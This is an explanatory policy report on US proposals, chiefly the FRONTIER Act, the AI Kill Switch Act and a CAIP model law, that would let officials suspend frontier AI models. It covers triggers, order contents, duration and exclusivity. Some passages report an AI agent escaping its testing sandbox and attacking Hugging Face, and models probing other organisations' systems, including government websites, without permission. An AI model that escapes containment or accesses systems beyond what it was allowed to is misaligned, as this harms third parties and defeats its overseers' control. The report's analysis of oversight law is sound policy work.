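# Emergency orders to suspend frontier AI models, and what follows if a firm keeps operating one

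## What an emergency order to suspend an AI model is, and where the law stands

An emergency order to suspend an AI model is a binding government command that requires a developer to immediately stop or restrict its work with a particular model, before any trial. The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which only a handful of companies build. As of early December 2026, no American statute creates such a power specifically for AI, though members of Congress have proposed several versions of one. In June, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to force models from the AI company Anthropic offline.

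Any such law has to define which models count as frontier models, and the two bills now before the House do this differently. The FRONTIER Act, whose text the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) posted in July, sets a threshold of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to an existing model as well as the original training run. The AI Kill Switch Act uses dollar thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only if training the system cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and, where the firm offers the system to others, the firm also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

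### What the government would be stopping

Developers build, or train, a model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. An order against training would require a company two months into a three-month training run to stop and leave the model unfinished.

Deployment means making a model available to outside users. If a company offers a model through a chat app, an order against deployment would require it to cut off the app's users, but its own staff could keep working with the model.

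Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, whether or not outsiders have access. A typical case is engineers using an unreleased model to write the code for its successor. Customers would not notice whether this work had stopped or was continuing in breach of an order, so internal use is the hardest of these activities to police from outside.

The FRONTIER Act would cover all of this. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. "Development" usually covers more than training. In the June draft that the Act grew out of, the definition also included evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it met safety thresholds. An order that used the word in that sense would stop a developer's own safety tests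 as well as the training run, unless the order exempted those tests.

An order need not switch a model off completely. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of AI models to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". A throttled model still runs, but more slowly or for fewer users.

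### Other ways a model can be off the market

People often run the emergency order together with four other things that can keep a model out of use.

An emergency order applies to a specific model, and the government must justify it with evidence about that model. A general moratorium stops a whole class of AI activity. The best-known request for one, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous.

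A court injunction can have the same practical effect as an emergency order, but a judge issues it, and the party requesting it has to make its case first. Anthropic prefers this route. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the company has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for a suspension, and no other department, agency or officer could impose one. An injunction need not be much slower than an emergency order, since American judges can grant temporary orders within hours and before any trial.

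Under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until the government approves it, whereas a law that provides only for emergency orders lets the developer release and operate a model until the government acts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that senior officials in the Trump administration had considered mandatory licensing before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Bullock regards the June action against Anthropic as a de facto licensing regime.

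Lastly, a firm may choose to hold a model back. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that Google had not publicly released its latest cybersecurity model by late July, and had not confirmed why. A firm that makes such a choice can legally reverse it at any time.

The word "moratorium" is also used in two debates unrelated to suspending a model. One is about proposals to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws, such as the three-year bar described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The other is about the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt the construction and upgrading of data centers, according to its summary, *Section by Section*.

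### How the subject reached Congress

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems Bullock calls unprecedented. Until then the White House had mostly dismissed talk of national security risks from AI and had focused on overriding state safety laws. After Mythos, it issued an executive order for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Mythos had moved her to join Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a federal bill. The export-control order against Anthropic followed on June 12.

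The second event was a break-in. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. According to TechRepublic, the system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during the test and attacked a real company. The test involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast. Because this was internal use, an order against deployment alone would not have covered that model.

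Two days later, on July 23, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, referred to a system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach, because it applies to systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

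The emergency power seems to have been a late addition to the Obernolte–Trahan project. Bullock listed the main provisions on catastrophic risk in the June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, information sharing on cyber threats and cooperation with allies. The list does not include a power to suspend a model, but the FRONTIER Act had one seven weeks later. The June order may have prompted the addition. Bullock criticized that order for resting on improvised and legally doubtful authority and for giving the company no due process. But in their July 23 statements, the sponsors talked about audits, uniform national standards and the breakout, and did not mention Anthropic.

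### Where each proposal stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) did not move between July and early September, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It remained before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also hoped to add language in response to the Hugging Face incident, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor.

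On November 19, after the November 3 elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. The July text would stop states from adding their own substantive duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, while the revision would override only state laws that are less protective than the Act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the revision would also set up an Office of AI Security and impose civil penalties for near misses. At the end of November, the revision still had no bill text.

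The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. On November 18 House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. At an event on December 1 he also promised a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to Saxena (2026), *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

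A newer proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. So far it exists only as an outline, which they released on November 19. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to halt any model that presents a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors have yet to settle how serious the danger must be and what evidence would establish it. Beyer says they are still taking advice on the text.

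Two other drafts are circulating. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was showing lawmakers its own draft. Under it, a judge could suspend a model only over an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The News International reports that Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

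California may act separately. The state already has a law on frontier AI, as do New York and Illinois, but these laws cover published safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. On November 18 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration released recommendations that go further, including authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor-elect has said he will take them up with the legislature starting in January. Bureau of AI, a blog on risk management, complains that neither California nor the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have defined what emergency would trigger the power. The complaint is fair, though it is early to expect a definition from an outline and a set of recommendations.

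Any federal bill that has not passed both chambers by the time the new Congress convenes on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. They would face a friendlier Congress, since Democrats are set to hold both the House and the Senate, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) point out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the president's veto to be the real obstacle, because the administration wants to regulate AI lightly. That may be right about AI legislation in general, but the White House's response to a bill on emergency orders is harder to predict, because this same administration took a model away from the public in June.

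### Notice, knowledge and the points in dispute

If a firm keeps operating a suspended model, its liability will depend largely on what it knew. Firms usually learn of an order through service, the formal delivery of the order to the party it names. A firm has actual notice if it knows the order exists, however it found out. A violation is knowing if the violator is aware of the facts that make the conduct a breach, and willful if the violator also knows that the conduct is unlawful. This difference can decide whether anyone goes to prison, because the FRONTIER Act reserves criminal penalties for willful violations of an emergency order, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk.

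There are five main positions on the power to suspend AI models. Some people want governments to be able to halt whole classes of AI activity. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would limit the power to individual models and require a written finding and a time limit. Lieu and Moran would start by requiring developers to build and maintain shutdown controls long before anyone needs them. The June order against Anthropic rests on the view that the executive can already stop a model under existing law. Others think no official should have a standing power to suspend models.

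These camps disagree about who should decide and how much proof the decision should require, but an order's effect also depends on three other questions. The first is why a firm that operates a model after actual notice of the order should count as a knowing violator, even if it sincerely believes the order is invalid. The second is whether the firm may keep the model running while it contests the order, or must shut it down first and ask a court for a stay, which would suspend the order during the challenge. The third is whether firms obey stop orders in practice and whether governments withdraw mistaken ones.

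## The case for a broad moratorium power

When the 2023 open letter called for a moratorium, no American statute gave anyone the authority to impose one. A year later the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, drafted the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would let the President and a new federal agency stop a single model or all frontier AI work in the country. CAIP released a revised version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, the following April.

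Both are model laws, complete drafts that an outside group offers to legislators to introduce, adapt or borrow from. Congress has enacted neither. CAIP conceded in *Model Legislation* (2025) that the second was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing, but considered it roughly the minimum that would give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival".

### Who could act, and on what grounds

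The emergency powers in the 2024 text supplement a permit system that a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would run. The President would appoint its Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. According to *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary on the bill, a system trained with fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations would at first count as low-concern and face no restrictions. Developers of medium-concern systems would have to register their training plans and test for dangerous capabilities every month. A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, training, possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. The 10<sup>24</sup> threshold is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's, and Mowshowitz, who supports most of the bill, thinks it is too low.

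According to Mowshowitz, the President could declare an emergency because of a national security risk related to AI. The declaration could last up to a year, and a longer one would need Congress. Because a risk is enough, the President could act before an AI system had hurt anyone. Mowshowitz mentions no requirement to trace the risk to a particular model, and such a requirement would make little sense for a power that covers the whole industry.

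### What the government could do

Suspending permits is the simplest of the listed powers. Each permit covers one activity, so the government could suspend a developer's deployment permit and leave its training permit in place, or suspend all its permits at once. But medium-concern systems need no permits, so the text adds a power to stop any action related to frontier AI. A milder option is to let a developer continue if it takes required safety precautions.

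The next two powers deal with the weights and chips that remain after a developer stops. A suspended model still exists as a file that someone could steal, copy or restart, so the government could seize the weights. This would work less well than seizing a physical object, because taking one copy doesn't remove the others. The government could also limit access to hardware, since nobody can run a frontier model without large numbers of specialized chips. A separate part of the Act would require owners to register such chips, so the agency would already know where many of them were.

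The government could then go beyond individual developers and issue a general moratorium. A final catch-all would permit "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator thinks necessary "to protect against an imminent major security risk".

In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, described how enforcement would work. After a presidential declaration, the Administrator could have hardware and software seized or destroyed. Guards could remove people from facilities and take "full possession and control of specified locations or equipment", and the Administrator could call on the FBI and the federal marshals. The 2024 text would also make it a felony to ignore an emergency order.

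There is a practical reason for a list this long. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less, and governments have to focus on inference, the running of a finished model. A law that only allowed the government to stop training runs would not let it stop a firm from running a model that already existed.

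### How long the powers would last

The year that Mowshowitz describes applies to a presidential declaration, but Chilson's main complaint is about what the Administrator could do without one. In his reading, the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that this was wrong and that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval".

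Neither Chilson nor Green-Lowe quotes the clause. All three figures could be right if the Administrator could act alone for two months, or for up to six months in total with the President's approval, while the President's own declaration could last a year. That is a guess, and even if it is correct, Chilson was wrong about whose authority the last four months rested on. Green-Lowe is probably more reliable on the two-month limit, because he ran the organization that wrote the text and was publicly correcting a specific number, though he also had an obvious interest in making the power sound modest.

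The correction matters less than either man's tone suggests. Green-Lowe disputes the duration but does not deny that the Administrator could halt the whole industry. Even by his figure, an appointed official could stop every frontier developer in the country for two months before an elected one had to agree. A halt that long could ruin a training run or drive away a large share of a company's customers. But officials may need about two months to work out what had gone wrong in a real emergency, so a much shorter limit could expire before they finished.

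### What changed in 2025

The 2025 version would apply to far fewer companies. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said that the Act would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow AI systems with limited applications. The $1 billion threshold is ten times the training cost in the AI Kill Switch Act.

The permit system also changed. Under the 2024 text, panels of three officials would score each application with help from private technical evaluators. Under the 2025 text, a developer would first have to persuade independent auditors that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A renamed agency, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

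The emergency powers stayed, with "provisions for compensating innocent parties". CAIP's announcement does not define an innocent party, but the phrase most naturally covers companies that lose money under an order although their own models posed no danger. A general moratorium would put many companies in that position. If one developer's model got out of control and the government halted all frontier training, every other developer would lose money because of a danger it had not caused.

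Compensating companies makes a broad order fairer. It may also restrain officials, because each extra company they stop adds to the government's bill, but that expense could make them hesitate when they ought to act. Single training runs cost over $1 billion, so paying for an industry-wide halt of even a few weeks would be very expensive.

### The argument from speed and irreversibility

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wants these powers because it thinks AI could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse. Its examples are terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, AI destabilizing the international order until war breaks out, and AI escaping human control. In CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Green-Lowe argues that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with such risks, and that the government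 must be ready "to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency".

The case for legislating in advance is that Congress would be too slow once an emergency had begun. More than four months after the Hugging Face breach in 2026, neither chamber had voted on the FRONTIER Act. One commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it takes four to six years to get from the start of legislation to an enforceable rule, because after a law passes, a new agency needs money, staff and then a year or two to write its regulations. Congress can move much faster when it is frightened, but even a few weeks might be too long.

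The argument from irreversibility is that letting a dangerous model through is a worse mistake than halting a harmless one. The government can lift an order, but nobody can get back every copy of a model once its developer publishes the weights. Under the 2024 text, permit officials are to consider that an open-source system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market". Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to the appeals process and thinks the bill gives companies too many chances to appeal. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because they most want to avoid punishing an innocent person, but Mowshowitz thinks an AI regulator should most want to avoid letting a dangerous model through.

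These are good reasons to let the government act before a trial, but weaker reasons to let it stop everyone. An official can sign an order against one model as quickly as an order against all of them, so a general moratorium is only worth having if the danger cannot be tied to one model or developer. For example, thieves might be running copies of a stolen model on rented chips in places investigators had not identified, or someone might publish a cheap method for removing the safeguards from every leading model. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, an order naming OpenAI's models would have been enough once OpenAI had disclosed what its agent had done.

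A mistaken halt is not fully reversible either. Lifting the order would not give companies back the time or customers they had lost, and people who depended on the models would have gone without them. This loss is much smaller than a catastrophe, but false alarms may be far more common, and the argument from irreversibility only works if it accounts for both the size and the frequency of errors.

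An American moratorium would also be limited to people whom American law can reach. In a comment under a copy of Mowshowitz's *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, one reader objected that the bill treated the United States as the only country able to build advanced AI. The reader argued that, without similar agencies elsewhere, another country could build the system American developers were forbidden to build. Another reader replied that other countries tend to follow American policy. The objection seems stronger against a year-long moratorium than against a two-month halt, which could contain a particular danger in the United States even if work continued abroad.

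Some British legislators want a similarly broad power. TechRound reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI support it. The amendment would let ministers shut down AI systems or whole data centers in the event of a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. Shutting down a data center would be quick and hard to evade, but it would cut off every other customer whose software runs there.

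### Objections to the catch-all and the severability clause

Chilson calls the emergency powers "dictatorial". The catch-all has limits, since an action must be consistent with the rest of the Act and respond to an imminent risk. But the Administrator decides what is necessary, and a court might do little more than confirm that the Administrator sincerely believed the action was necessary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is much narrower and would let the government act only after a listed incident, only against the company at issue, and only in proportion to the incident.

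Chilson also objects to how the 2024 text would weaken outside checks on the agency's ordinary rules. New federal rules often cannot take effect for 60 days, so that Congress can review them, but the Administrator could skip the wait by finding that delay would be dangerous. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could reissue it with one important threshold or penalty changed by 20 percent, and the law would treat it as a different rule. Mowshowitz defends the first provision, because Congress could still overturn the rule afterward, but agrees with Chilson about the second and would delete it.

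Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, attacked the severability clause. Most large statutes have one, usually to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down a part. CAIP's version opens with a warning that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It then keeps the remainder in force unless doing so would make major security risks worse. It also calls for judges to amend an unconstitutional provision instead of striking it down, so that it reduces risk as far as the Constitution permits. Mittelsteadt paraphrased the clause as a claim that AI is "too scary to follow the constitution" and that courts therefore could not strike down the law.

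This misreads the clause, which explicitly keeps judges within the Constitution. Mowshowitz also calls the clause good law. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance by treating the penalty as a tax. Mowshowitz suggests that if the Court had found the penalty was not a tax, a clause like CAIP's could have let the judges turn it into one and carry out what Congress intended.

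A better objection than Mittelsteadt's is that the clause would require a court that found the general moratorium unconstitutional to design a narrower one. American judges interpret statutes and sometimes strike them down, but they do not normally write new ones, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. The court would have to decide which companies to include and for how long, with little guidance beyond an instruction to reduce risk as much as possible. Developers would not know what the government could lawfully order until the court had finished.

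### What is the alternative?

Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers and accepts that a government may invent an emergency to use them. But he asks critics what a President should do after concluding that an AI system poses an imminent threat to human survival. He argues that asking Congress for a law would take too long and that doing nothing would be "rather insane". He expects that a President would shut the system down anyway, under whatever authority was available, and he would prefer a power that Congress had openly granted and defined.

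Chilson's article does not answer the question, which had a partial answer even in 2024. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation, but that existing laws, including export controls, could provide some of it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic bore this out, and Mowshowitz was right that the executive would not wait for Congress. The order also shows that a President has some power without CAIP's law, at least over a company that complies.

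The challenge is also easier to meet now because others have proposed narrower powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would reserve an emergency authority for threats that outpace the ordinary safety standards, with prompt court review of its use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act against a particular model. Either would give the President a way to act against a dangerous system without giving one official control of the whole industry. Supporters of a general moratorium can still argue that if a stolen model is running in unknown places, the government might not know whom to name in an order.

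## The case for a narrow, time-limited order: the FRONTIER Act

Every order under the FRONTIER Act would have to name one developer and at least one of its models. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted to halt five companies at once would need five orders, each with its own justification. The power would therefore be of little use against a stolen model in unknown hands, but it would also be hard to use against the whole industry.

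The power is in section 8, which takes up about a fifth of the bill text that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan posted.

### What the Secretary would have to find

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that a developer's work with it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Property damage includes damage to intangible property but not a fall in the value of shares.

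The harm must also come from listed conduct by the model. One kind is giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Others are carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, doing something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful federal government activity.

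In the Hugging Face breach in July, an agent escaped its sandbox and attacked a real company, which is at least one thing on the definition's list. The Secretary would also need to find a material risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one platform does not establish that by itself. But the definition covers risks as well as past harm, so the escape could still be evidence of what the same model might do next.

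*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several similar cases. That month Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had entered or probed other organizations' systems without permission. In OpenAI's case, the targets included American and Australian government websites. The bill would require a developer that lost control of a model to report it within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. Most such incidents would probably lead to a report rather than an order.

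The bill's definition of "imminent" is broader than the word suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk, not the disaster, to be present or impending. Under a literal reading, a model that might cause a disaster in five years presents a risk today. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would make "imminent" almost meaningless and because section 8 elsewhere treats imminence as a matter of how much time is left. But a Secretary who wanted to act early could make a respectable argument from the text. If Congress wants the power to be as narrow as supporters describe, it should define imminence by when the harm is likely to happen.

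### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding. The order requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and no technical assessment is needed.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, for example by cutting off a customer who was misusing the model or disconnecting an agent from the internet. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so a few hours might be enough in an urgent case. If the danger were too immediate even for a short delay, the Secretary could skip the warning, but would have to serve a written explanation for skipping it with the order and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterward.

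A final order requires the finding itself, in a written statement that gives the factual basis and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must also apply them to the case and attach the result. The Secretary does not have to publish any methods, though, and without them the department would not have to produce a technical assessment. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

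The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and a provisional order lasts at most 45 days. It can end sooner if the developer asks for a hearing, because it then lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the developer's objections. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the suspension ends, and another provisional order against the same activity would need materially different facts. The department therefore has about six weeks to turn a suspicion into a case it can defend in writing. According to CAIP's director, the group's 2024 model law would have given an official two months to halt the whole industry without the President's approval.

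### What an order contains

Each order, provisional or final, would have to include seven things:

1. the developer and the model or models covered;
2. a reasonably specific description of the acts or circumstances that create the risk;
3. the basis for the order, which is preliminary in a provisional order and the full written finding in a final one;
4. the activities that the developer must stop or limit;
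5. a timeline for compliance;
6. the criteria for lifting the order;
7. any corrective action that could remove the danger.

The order would take effect as soon as the government served it, but the timeline lets the Secretary give a company time to wind down safely, which matters if hospitals or utilities have built the model into their systems. The last item applies only where a fix exists, and the Secretary could suspend a model even if nobody knew how to make it safe.

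For a developer, the most useful part of the order is probably the criteria for lifting it. These might tell the company to install a particular safeguard and pass a particular test. However, the bill does not require the criteria to be measurable. A Secretary could technically meet the requirement with something like "when the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk", which could leave the company guessing at what would satisfy the government.

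The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone with actual notice who joins them in the prohibited work. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison if the violation is willful.

### Restrictions short of a shutdown

The Secretary could aim an order at particular users, purposes or channels of access. If a model was dangerous mainly because it could write novel cyber weapons, the Secretary might limit access to vetted security researchers and leave the company's other models alone. The order could also depend on facts such as whether a safeguard is in place. The developer could then run the model only while a specified filter was working.

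Outside testers could also keep studying a model whose deployment was suspended, because the bill's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. An order against development or internal use might stop that work unless the Secretary wrote in an exception.

These options make the power easier to justify, since a mistaken partial restriction does less harm than a mistaken total one. The bill does not require the Secretary to choose the mildest restriction that would work, but the duty to lift an order "in whole or in part" comes close to such a requirement, because the Secretary must remove any part that the danger no longer justifies. A developer subject to a total shutdown could argue on the first day that a filter would be enough and that the rest of the order should be lifted.

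### Modified and derived models

Under Section 8, an order also covers any model made by modifying the suspended model's weights, unless the order provides otherwise. This prevents a company from evading the order by making a small change to the model and renaming it. The bill's examples of modification are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), quantization (storing the weights with less precision), pruning (removing some of them) and merging the model with another.

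The order would also cover derived models, meaning new models that learn in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often train a new model on a strong model's answers, a method called distillation, and the new model can gain many of the original's abilities even though it shares none of its weights. This rule covers only models developed after the order is served, but the Secretary could add an earlier one by amending the order.

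Both rules make sense, but they could hinder a developer that is trying to comply. Retraining a dangerous model to make it safer produces a modified model, which the order also covers. If the order suspended all development, the developer would need the Secretary's permission to retrain the model. The description of corrective action would presumably give that permission, but if the Secretary could not identify a fix, the developer might not be allowed to look for one.

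"In substantial part" is also vague. Suppose a company has used a model for months to write training material for its successor, and an order arrives halfway through the successor's training. The bill does not settle whether the company developed the successor "after service", or how much of the training material would make it a derived model. A careful company would stop the run and ask. An order meant for one model could delay the next, which may be right if the successor is likely to have the same dangerous ability.

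An order binds only the developer's corporate family and people acting in concert with the developer, so if a model's weights have already been published, strangers who downloaded them can keep running it. The Secretary could stop the developer from hosting the model, but that might achieve very little by then.

### How an order ends

A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Each renewal can last up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

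If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1 and issued a final order on the last possible day, April 15, the model could stay suspended until July 14 without a renewal. To keep it suspended for a full year, the Secretary would have to renew the order three times and make four written findings in all. The Secretary could write much the same finding each time, but would have to account for whatever the developer had done to fix the model since the last one. This gives the developer a reason to work on repairs during the suspension.

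The Secretary must also lift an order early if the developer meets the stated criteria, or to the extent that the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. After refusing an application, the Secretary can quickly reject later ones that offer no substantial new facts.

The duty to rescind is a weak protection because the official who issued the order would also decide whether the danger had passed. A Secretary who had frightened the public with a suspension in March would be reluctant to announce in April that it was unnecessary. The 90-day limit is a better protection because the suspension ends even if the Secretary does nothing.

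### Publication and reports to Congress

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders. Customers would notice if a popular chatbot disappeared, and section 8 does not forbid the company from explaining why. But if the government suspended a model that a developer used only internally, the public might not find out for six weeks.

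Within three days of issuing any order, the Secretary would have to send a copy to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers of Congress, along with the reasons and any technical assessment. The committees would also get notice within seven days of an order ending, and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. They would have no vote on an order, so their influence would come from hearings, publicity and the threat of amending the law.

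### The 72-hour referral

The bill would create independent verification organizations, private firms with a federal license to judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. If one determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours for consideration of an emergency order. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral.

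The verifiers would be well placed to spot problems, since developers would have to show them unredacted records and give them access to staff and systems. But they would also have a motive not to report problems, because each developer would choose its own verifier. To counter this, under the bill a verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

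Only "very large" developers would need a verifier. The threshold is more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and still not need a verifier. He wants meeting either condition to be enough. Smaller frontier developers would send incident reports to the Under Secretary, who would have no explicit duty to pass an alarming one to the Secretary.

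The verifiers would also arrive late. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier. Section 8 has no such delay, so for perhaps a year and a half the Secretary could suspend a model without the bill's main source of warnings about which models to suspend.

### The exclusivity clause as a limit on the President

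Section 8 would also take power away from the executive. It would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

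The clause addresses the risk that officials in a hurry may suspend a model under an older law, which requires neither deadlines nor written reasons, instead of section 8, which requires both. In June the Commerce Department, which would hold the new power, used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline.

Whether the clause would have stopped the June order depends on the reason for the order. The clause applies to actions that officials take "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the department ordered a model offline, saying it wanted to preserve America's military lead by keeping foreign governments away from the model's hacking abilities. This is a national security reason, but it does not depend on any incident that might kill 50 people or cost $1 billion, so on its face the clause would not apply.

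The developer could argue that the stated reason was a pretext. Help with cyber weapons is on the bill's list, and if officials had spent the previous week warning of a devastating attack, a judge might conclude that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their motive. But the developer would have to prove that motive, possibly from classified records, and American judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. A disciplined administration could avoid much of this legal risk by keeping the word "catastrophe" out of its documents.

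The clause creates an odd incentive because it would restrain the government most in the cases where quick action is easiest to justify. An official who believes a model may soon kill thousands of people must use section 8, with its written finding and 90-day limit. For a vaguer worry about foreign competition, the official could use another law, if one fits, and might face fewer limits.

Congress could instead make section 8 the only way to take a frontier model off the market for any national security reason. This would close the gap, but it would also block ordinary export restrictions, such as a ban on serving customers in a hostile country, unless the drafters wrote exceptions for them. A more modest fix would require any order that has the effect of suspending a model for American users to go through section 8, whatever the reason. This rule would leave most export controls alone but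 still cover an order that took a model away from everyone.

The clause could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no authority to act on an imminent catastrophic risk. Adding a sentence to the Kill Switch Act that refers to section 8 would solve this.

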